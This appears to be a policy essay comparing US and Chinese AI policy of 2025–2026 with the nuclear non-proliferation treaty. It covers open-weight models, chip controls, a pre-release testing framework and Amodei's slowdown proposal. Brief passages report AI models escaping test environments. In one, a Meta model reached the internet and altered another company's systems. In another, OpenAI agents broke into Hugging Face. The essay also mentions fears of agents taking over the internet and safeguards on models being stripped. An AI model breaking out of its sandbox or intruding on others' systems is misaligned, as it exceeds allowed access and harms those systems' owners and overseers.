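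In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA without leaving the treaty. Iranian politicians said that inspections had failed to protect their country and that two nuclear-armed states had attacked it without being punished. Iran may also have wanted to hide what was left of its enriched uranium. Whatever Iran's reasons, inspectors lost access, and the United States lost its best source of information about the programme it had tried to destroy.

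## What does the United States promote, restrict and ask of others in AI?

The United States has not yet formally asked any country to forgo frontier AI. It tries to slow China's progress by withholding advanced chips, and presses allies to withhold chipmaking equipment too. It also wants other countries to buy American AI, and it supports American companies that publish open-weight models. President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown at home and global AI rules.

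### Open-weight models and exports

The White House supported open-weight models in America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. It wrote that such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research, and it wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". It also noted that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the developer of a closed model.

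Under the plan, each developer still decides whether to publish its weights. The White House told agencies to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. By the summer of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering further measures to encourage American developers to publish weights, according to Marta Granados Hernández and Ian Hoerr, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

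Officials justified all this by citing competition with China and benefits to American business. Unlike the nuclear powers, which in 1968 offered help with civil nuclear energy in return for a promise, they did not offer other countries open models on such terms.

The Action Plan also called for exporting American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In an executive order the same day, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from data-centre hardware to finished applications. The models in these packages can be closed, which gives Washington some influence over the buyers. It has much less influence over people who download models with published weights, although they still need chips to run them.

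### The August 2026 testing framework

In early June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary process for frontier AI developers to deal with the government before releasing a model. The deadline was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the result to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings.

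The framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It does not clearly define the last two conditions. A company that takes part gives the government 30 days to review the model before release. During that time, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. The text explicitly states that it does not restrict open models once they are released.

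News outlets disagreed about whose open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering US companies' models. The Shanghai news site Guancha relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models would not need American safety tests either (*硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试*, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) did not mention any limit by nationality.

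The reports are compatible if Axios is right that the framework covers only closed models, because an open model would then be exempt whoever made it. The exemption therefore very probably covers both American and Chinese open models, though only the unpublished text could confirm it. Chinese developers would have had little reason to volunteer for review anyway. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The government can still restrict exempt Chinese models under other powers.

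At the same meeting, officials told the companies that they might later extend the framework to open models, which are currently exempt (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Daily Signal).

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the US government's AI risk review should cover models whose weights are published. His example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) is Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would put that version outside the review.

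A common argument for the exemption is that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes within minutes, so a test of the original would reveal little about the versions that criminals use. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too. A stronger answer is that a test before release matters most for open models, which the framework exempts, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release.

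### Chips and computing power

The most important American restrictions are on chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised ones and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. These restrictions have changed often.

| Date | Decision | Main countries or buyers affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department requires licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | China |
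| October 2023 | It tightens the limits after Nvidia redesigns chips to stay just below them | China and several dozen other countries |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration limits chip exports to most of the world and controls the weights of the most capable closed models | All countries except 18 close allies |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the January rule | The same countries |
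| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government | Approved buyers in China |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Data centres with Chinese customers |

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries.

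The January 2025 rule was the closest the United States has come to deciding how much AI computing power each country may have. Close allies could import American chips freely, most other countries faced a cap, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The controls on model weights did not apply to published weights. A country under a cap could therefore have downloaded the best open models but could not have bought enough American chips to train a rival to the best closed ones.

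The Trump administration withdrew this rule days before companies had to comply with it. The Commerce Department said, in part, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Henry Owen of the State Department had used nearly the same phrase in 1967 about the countries that Washington wanted to sign the nuclear treaty. If resentment in the downgraded countries helped to end the caps, the rule was withdrawn partly because those countries considered it illegitimate. But Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had also lobbied hard against the caps, and the new administration wanted to export more, so it might have dropped them anyway.

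The H200 decision also weakens the claim that chip controls are purely about security. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time, though it was not the company's best chip, and the US government took a share of the proceeds.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the administration ordered that foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, lose access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then restored access. Granados Hernández and Hoerr count this among several reversals that have left allies unsure whether they can rely on American models. They think the secrecy of the August framework adds to this uncertainty, because allies cannot see which tests a model must pass or whether officials have changed them.

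The cut-off was temporary, but it matters for any deal that offers access to closed models in return for restraint. The foreign users lost access because of a decision in Washington, even though they had broken no agreement. A government that gave up its own frontier AI for such access would want some protection against a similar cut-off.

### Distillation and Chinese open models

A developer without enough chips can partly catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. American officials object when Chinese companies distill American models without permission. By May 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to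 defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The dispute became more urgent in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Granados Hernández and Hoerr write that it cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, using chips covered by export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hinted at sanctions on Chinese companies that practise distillation.

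Officials had several ways to restrict Chinese open models. The Commerce Department could put a developer on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American users who had no licence. Security agencies could publicly advise against using the models. In 2025 the administration had also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The administration had not chosen an approach when it presented the testing framework in August.

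Supporters of restricting Chinese open-weight models argued that the models were built on stolen technology and were unsafe. Britain's AI Security Institute had found it easy to get past their cybersecurity safeguards. Dean Ball, who drafted the Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, favoured official guidance that would make American companies more wary of using them. But nearly 200 start-ups told the administration they relied on the Chinese models because they could not afford the frontier ones.

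If Washington banned Chinese open models because nobody can control weights after release, it would find it hard to defend promoting American open models, since the same is true of their weights. A ban based on theft would be more consistent, since it would depend on how a particular company had trained its model.

### The dispute among American companies

Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies responded to the prospect of restrictions by publishing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. More than 200 companies and organisations have now signed it, including OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models and did not sign at first.

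The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but said defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund more shared computing power and data. They wanted legal action against unlawful copying through distillation, but no broad limits on the technique.

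Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in late July that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thought a ban on Chinese models would mostly affect legitimate American businesses rather than the users he was worried about. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

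David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would shield Anthropic from competition but denied that this was the aim. The accusation fits the mandatory tests better than the ban, which Amodei had rejected, because tests might burden smaller developers more. However, the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

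The two sides disagreed about tests and about how much open models help attackers. Neither proposed asking other countries to promise not to build frontier AI. Amodei wanted to deny authoritarian governments the means to build it, and the letter's signatories were mainly concerned with what American companies could publish and use.

Congress was still considering both open-weight models and chip controls in December 2026. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, was lobbying lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they reduce costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026). Some lawmakers wanted to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill and were seeking Trump's approval, according to the Washington Sun.

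### What Washington has asked for

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in late September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Under both, officials would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

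In these passages, neither government committed to limiting the training or release of any model. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

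On 26 September, just after the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and likened fears about AI to what he called hoaxes, such as global warming. Asked about working with China, he answered, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). This is an odd position for a government that promotes open-weight models, which Chinese developers can download.

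Three days later the administration did ask for some restraint, but from American companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is about two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
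- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirement but leaves open later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. It quotes Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, as calling the accord only "a start". According to Reuters, the companies agreed in early December to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year.

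If the United States later asked other countries to forgo frontier AI, it could cite the accord as evidence that American companies accept controls. But the accord would be weak evidence of restraint, because the companies did not agree to stop at any level of capability. They also made their promises to their own president, and the accord gives foreign governments no right to see the audits or to object if a company ignores them.

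At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same disagreement.

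The only real sacrifice Washington has asked of other governments is to help deny technology to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that advanced chip factories need, adopted their own export controls after American pressure. The Action Plan called for more allies to do the same, and proposed tariffs and other penalties for countries that sold China what American companies could not. Allies that adopt such controls lose sales but remain free to build any AI they can.

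The United States can impose export controls without China's agreement, but it needs the cooperation of the countries that make the machines and host the data centres. If their governments thought Washington was restricting their companies while making exceptions for its own, as it did for Nvidia's H200, they could enforce the controls less strictly or ask for something in return.

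## Is the same complaint already being made about AI?

China is already making a similar complaint about AI, mostly over chips and the copying of models. In September 2026 its commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. A few days later its state media attacked Dario Amodei of Anthropic for wanting China's help in slowing AI while denying China the chips to build it. Developing countries have complained more about lacking computing power and a say in the rules than about any request to hold back.

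### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI systems had been helping to build their successors since about the summer, which had made progress drastically faster. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. He worried that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

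Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
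3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

On the third step, he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

But Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to protect the lead, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips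 or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad and on unauthorised distillation.

In this plan, chip controls give American companies time to be careful. If they are six months ahead, they can spend up to six extra months on safety without falling behind, or up to 18 if the controls stretch their lead to 18 months. Anthropic had said in a paper in May that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would also slow down, but only because it lacked chips, and American companies would never have to let it overtake them.

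An earlier proposal for a pause was more even-handed. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, it would have required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to act under the same conditions, so neither side would have had to accept a handicap first.

The US government disagreed with the main part of Amodei's essay. Four days before Amodei published it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The day after it appeared, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI, wins". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. So in September the Americans asking for restraint were people who ran companies, and the US government supported only the part of the plan that restricted China.

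Amodei has since proposed principles for American legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. If Congress adopted them, an American negotiator could at least tell China that American companies had accepted limits first.

### China's replies

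China's foreign ministry responded mildly to Amodei. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. He objected to Amodei's tone but did not accuse the United States of breaking a rule it applied to others.

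An editorial in the state-run Global Times was harsher. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and a disguised attempt to contain China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times news report carried by People's Daily Online, cites Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy. Xiang called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei said the world needed China's cooperation but also wanted to widen the American lead.

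The report quoted Amodei as saying that China had "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". He originally called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which means only that it is ahead of other autocracies.

Xiang's charge fairly describes what Amodei wants, but the two aims do not necessarily conflict. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. However, the Soviet Union could already build the missiles it agreed to limit, while China needs advanced chips to reach the frontier. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the practical difficulty to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

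China's commerce ministry used the words "double standards" on 9 September, before Amodei published his essay. It was answering the FBI and two other American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. (Stan presents very similar words from the ministry about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei.) In the statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that companies everywhere use distillation and that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused the United States of treating distillation as normal when American companies did it and as an attack when Chinese companies did.

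The two practices differ in what the developers permit, so this is not a good example of a double standard. Several Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow distillation, and DeepSeek has said so explicitly. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. An American company that distils a DeepSeek model may therefore have permission that a Chinese company distilling Claude lacks.

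The ministry could have made a better case by pointing to how American companies obtained their training data. Many used books and websites without asking the authors, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had taken from pirate libraries. A company with that history is not in a strong position to complain when someone else trains on its work without permission.

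Together, the Chinese charges of September 2026 allege several of the four kinds of double standard that critics have found in the nuclear treaty, though some of the charges do not allege any.

| Who made the charge | Against whom | What they said | Kind of double standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry | US government | It condemns distillation only when Chinese companies do it | Exceptions for friends |
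| Commerce ministry | US government | It wants a monopoly of computing power | Unequal rights |
| Foreign ministry | Nobody by name | Fear-mongering harms AI governance | None |
| Global Times editorial | Amodei | He uses safety as a cover for containing China | None, though it alleges a hidden motive |
| Xiang Ligang | Amodei | He wants China to help slow AI, and wants the United States further ahead | Essential for some, dangerous for others |
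| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Amodei and Anthropic | He wants to protect his company from Chinese open-source rivals | None, though she alleges a commercial motive |

The main complaint under Article VI has been about a broken promise, and none of these complaints is of that kind. The United States has not promised to limit its own AI in return for restraint by others, so China can call US policy unfair but cannot say that the United States has broken a promise.

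The complaints have not visibly reduced China's cooperation. In the same statement, the commerce ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States and noted that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue on AI. Both governments confirmed the dialogue after their summit later that month. Agreeing to talk requires little of China, however, and it might be less cooperative if Washington asked it to limit its models. The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). If China carried out that threat, it would be hard to tell how much it was reacting to unfairness and how much to the harm to its companies.

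### Charges against the companies

Many critics in both countries thought Amodei was acting in Anthropic's interest. Xiao told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political weight and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation.

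In the United States, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic would certainly gain from some of the plan, because it competes with Chinese developers. It had already cut them off on its own initiative. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on its behalf that since September 2025 it had refused to serve users in China or companies anywhere in the world that Chinese owners control. But the embedded evaluators and any limit on the rate of progress would also bind Anthropic, and a company that was ahead would have the most to lose from a slowdown. The commercial motive explains the requests about China better than it explains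 the rest of the essay.

Shultz comes closer to alleging a double standard. Amodei fears that China would use AI to dominate other countries militarily, but Shultz answers that the United States is the only country now relying on AI for military dominance, and that Anthropic enthusiastically supports the American armed forces. He concedes that the Chinese military has probably adopted AI in alarming ways too. Amodei's view is consistent if one thinks that democracies, but not dictatorships, can be trusted with such power. A Chinese official is unlikely to accept that premise, just as Jaswant Singh did not accept that nuclear weapons were safe only in the hands of the five countries that already had them.

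Not all of Amodei's American critics rejected the idea of keeping up with China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, since a country can have the best models and still lag in factories, energy or drones. Bauschard also warns that if China saw an overwhelming American lead coming, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

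Some Chinese engineers appear to feel strongly about this too. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and he compared Anthropic's control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that comments from China's technology community were overwhelmingly supportive and several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically.

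Zhang thinks Chinese analysts misread Amodei because they look for a commercial or political plot and underestimate how sincerely he believes that democracies should lead in AI. But seeing him as sincere may not help much. A Chinese engineer who learns that Amodei wants China behind on principle has no more reason to support a slowdown than one who thinks he only wants to sell more subscriptions.

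A freelance policy adviser raised a related problem in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The writer thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public more opposed to working with them against a common threat. The writer admits that the study was about public opinion rather than the leaders who make such decisions.

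### Open models are not yet part of the charge

The Chinese complaint is that the United States opposes open AI models. This is nearly the reverse of the charge that it promotes open-weight models while asking others to give up frontier AI, which is not among the charges described so far. The Global Times illustrated its report on Amodei with a cartoon captioned "US against open-source AI", and quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. The commerce ministry contrasted American restrictions with Chinese models that it said were open to businesses everywhere, including American ones.

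That account leaves out the White House's support for open-weight models and American companies' disagreement over them. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), American supporters of open models had blamed Anthropic in particular for pushing the Trump administration towards closed ones.

China has reasons not to criticise the United States for promoting open models. Chinese companies publish the best ones, and Xi Jinping presents the country as a pioneer of open-source AI. A Chinese official who called American open models reckless would invite the same criticism of Chinese ones. Washington also has not yet asked any country to forgo frontier AI, so it cannot fairly be accused of promoting open models while asking others to hold back. If it did make that request, a country with no open models of its own could make the accusation more easily than China could.

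### Access and inequality in other countries

Developing countries have made a different complaint, that a few rich countries and companies own the chips, data and models, and that the same countries write the rules. In 2023 the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, met in Havana with China and rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back their development. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none.

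India made access a main theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that AI should be democratised, particularly for developing countries. He said that some wanted to develop it in secret, while India thought that sharing the technology and opening the code would make it more useful. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said more bluntly that when a few control the algorithms and the digital infrastructure, the result is domination rather than innovation.

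African governments have mostly asked for money and equipment. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion to pay for computing centres, training and start-ups.

These complaints are about unequal rights, but they differ from India and Brazil's objections to the nuclear treaty in the 1960s. Those governments objected then to giving up a weapon that others would keep, whereas in Delhi they objected to having too little of a technology that nobody had asked them to give up. They also did not refuse to cooperate. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which supports wider access to AI on a voluntary basis. The American delegation endorsed it while saying it rejected global governance of AI.

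At the UN, developing countries have gained a forum but little else. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The dialogue's first meeting is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Its agenda includes the gap in countries' ability to use AI, open-source software and open models. Every government can take part, but the dialogue has no power to make anyone share chips or limit a model. China gained some goodwill on the subject in 2024, when the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI. The United States also supported that resolution.

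American allies have complained when Washington treated them less favorably than others. When the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, the European Commission objected that the caps applied to some EU members and not to others. The June 2026 cut-off of foreign users went further, separating Americans from everyone else. Granados Hernández and Hoerr worried mainly about reliability, which may lead a government to want a second supplier even if it does not consider the cut-off unfair.

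### China's own restrictions

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposed "technological monopolies" and barriers to the supply of AI technology. But its own market has never been fully open. China blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI also refuse to serve users in China, so access is restricted on both sides.

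On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to technology that developers had already published in open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

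The exemption makes the draft less hypocritical than it first appears, because a government that has downloaded a Chinese open model can keep using it. But the exemption covers only what is already public. Open-source exports that still need permission would go through a simplified licensing process. If Beijing decided that a new model was too valuable or too dangerous to publish, it could legally withhold it, and countries that had built their services on earlier versions would have to find another supplier or keep using the old ones.

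The Biden administration's withdrawn rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights, so the two governments evidently had similar ideas about what to keep to themselves. American chip controls still burden other countries much more than anything in the Chinese draft would, because another model is easier to find than another source of advanced chips. China can still reasonably complain about those controls, but it will have a harder time presenting itself as the defender of equal access if it also decides which of its own models the rest of the world may have.

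## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear treaty is a good guide to what governments would complain about if Washington asked them to forgo frontier AI, but a poorer guide to how much harm those complaints would do. Most of the differences between the two cases suggest more harm for AI. Governments would be complaining before they had signed anything, and China could offer them an alternative. The main difference that suggests less harm is that an AI agreement need not fix any country's rank permanently, whereas the treaty did so with its 1967 cut-off date.

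### What researchers have compared

Researchers have written a lot about nuclear lessons for AI, but little about fairness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or policy to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the first attempts to control the atom, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite bold proposals from the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI seem thinkable. She argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

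Hatz never mentions Article VI, and she attributes points about fairness to only two of the 43 works. Boudreaux and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Other works may discuss fairness in passages that Hatz did not summarise, but fairness is clearly not a main theme.

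One of the 43, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) by Wasil and colleagues, suggests that a broad AI agreement could reserve permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations, which would create a new inequality. Two newer papers pay more attention to unequal enforcement. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with nuclear weapons or Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends rules to prevent powerful actors from doing the same in AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that non-nuclear states have little control over enforcement, but still rates the legitimacy of nuclear inspections as adequate. Neither paper discusses a broken promise like the one in Article VI.

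### Is AI too different to control?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the whole framework in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear technology matters internationally mainly because of weapons. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have taken many chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

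Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries have. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a related objection. It sees AI as an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and thinks arms control, which counts and caps weapons, was not designed for such a competition.

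These objections are stronger against controlling AI in general than against controlling frontier AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model meets these conditions fairly well, but running a copy of a published model does not.

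If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value increases gradually, a country that used slightly older models would lose little by forgoing frontier models and would have less to resent. Access to American models would also be a weaker incentive to sign, so Washington would have to offer something else. They allow for one exception, that superintelligence might give its first developer a lasting advantage. A government that believed this would see a promise to forgo frontier AI as accepting permanent subordination, and would probably refuse almost any terms.

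### The line between civil and military use

The nuclear treaty lets a country have power stations but not bombs. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that "hard lines" like this one made it easier to stop the spread of weapons, and that AI has no such lines. The same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, disputes this account of the nuclear past. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most proliferation crises were about where to draw the line between peaceful and military uses, and that governments and experts settled this through long political, legal and technical negotiations. The record supports her. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised members without nuclear weapons the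 benefits of such explosions. Iran says that it enriches uranium for civil purposes. France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero go too far in writing that this has no peaceful use.

Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. AI negotiators could also settle for an imperfect control, such as a limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train one model.

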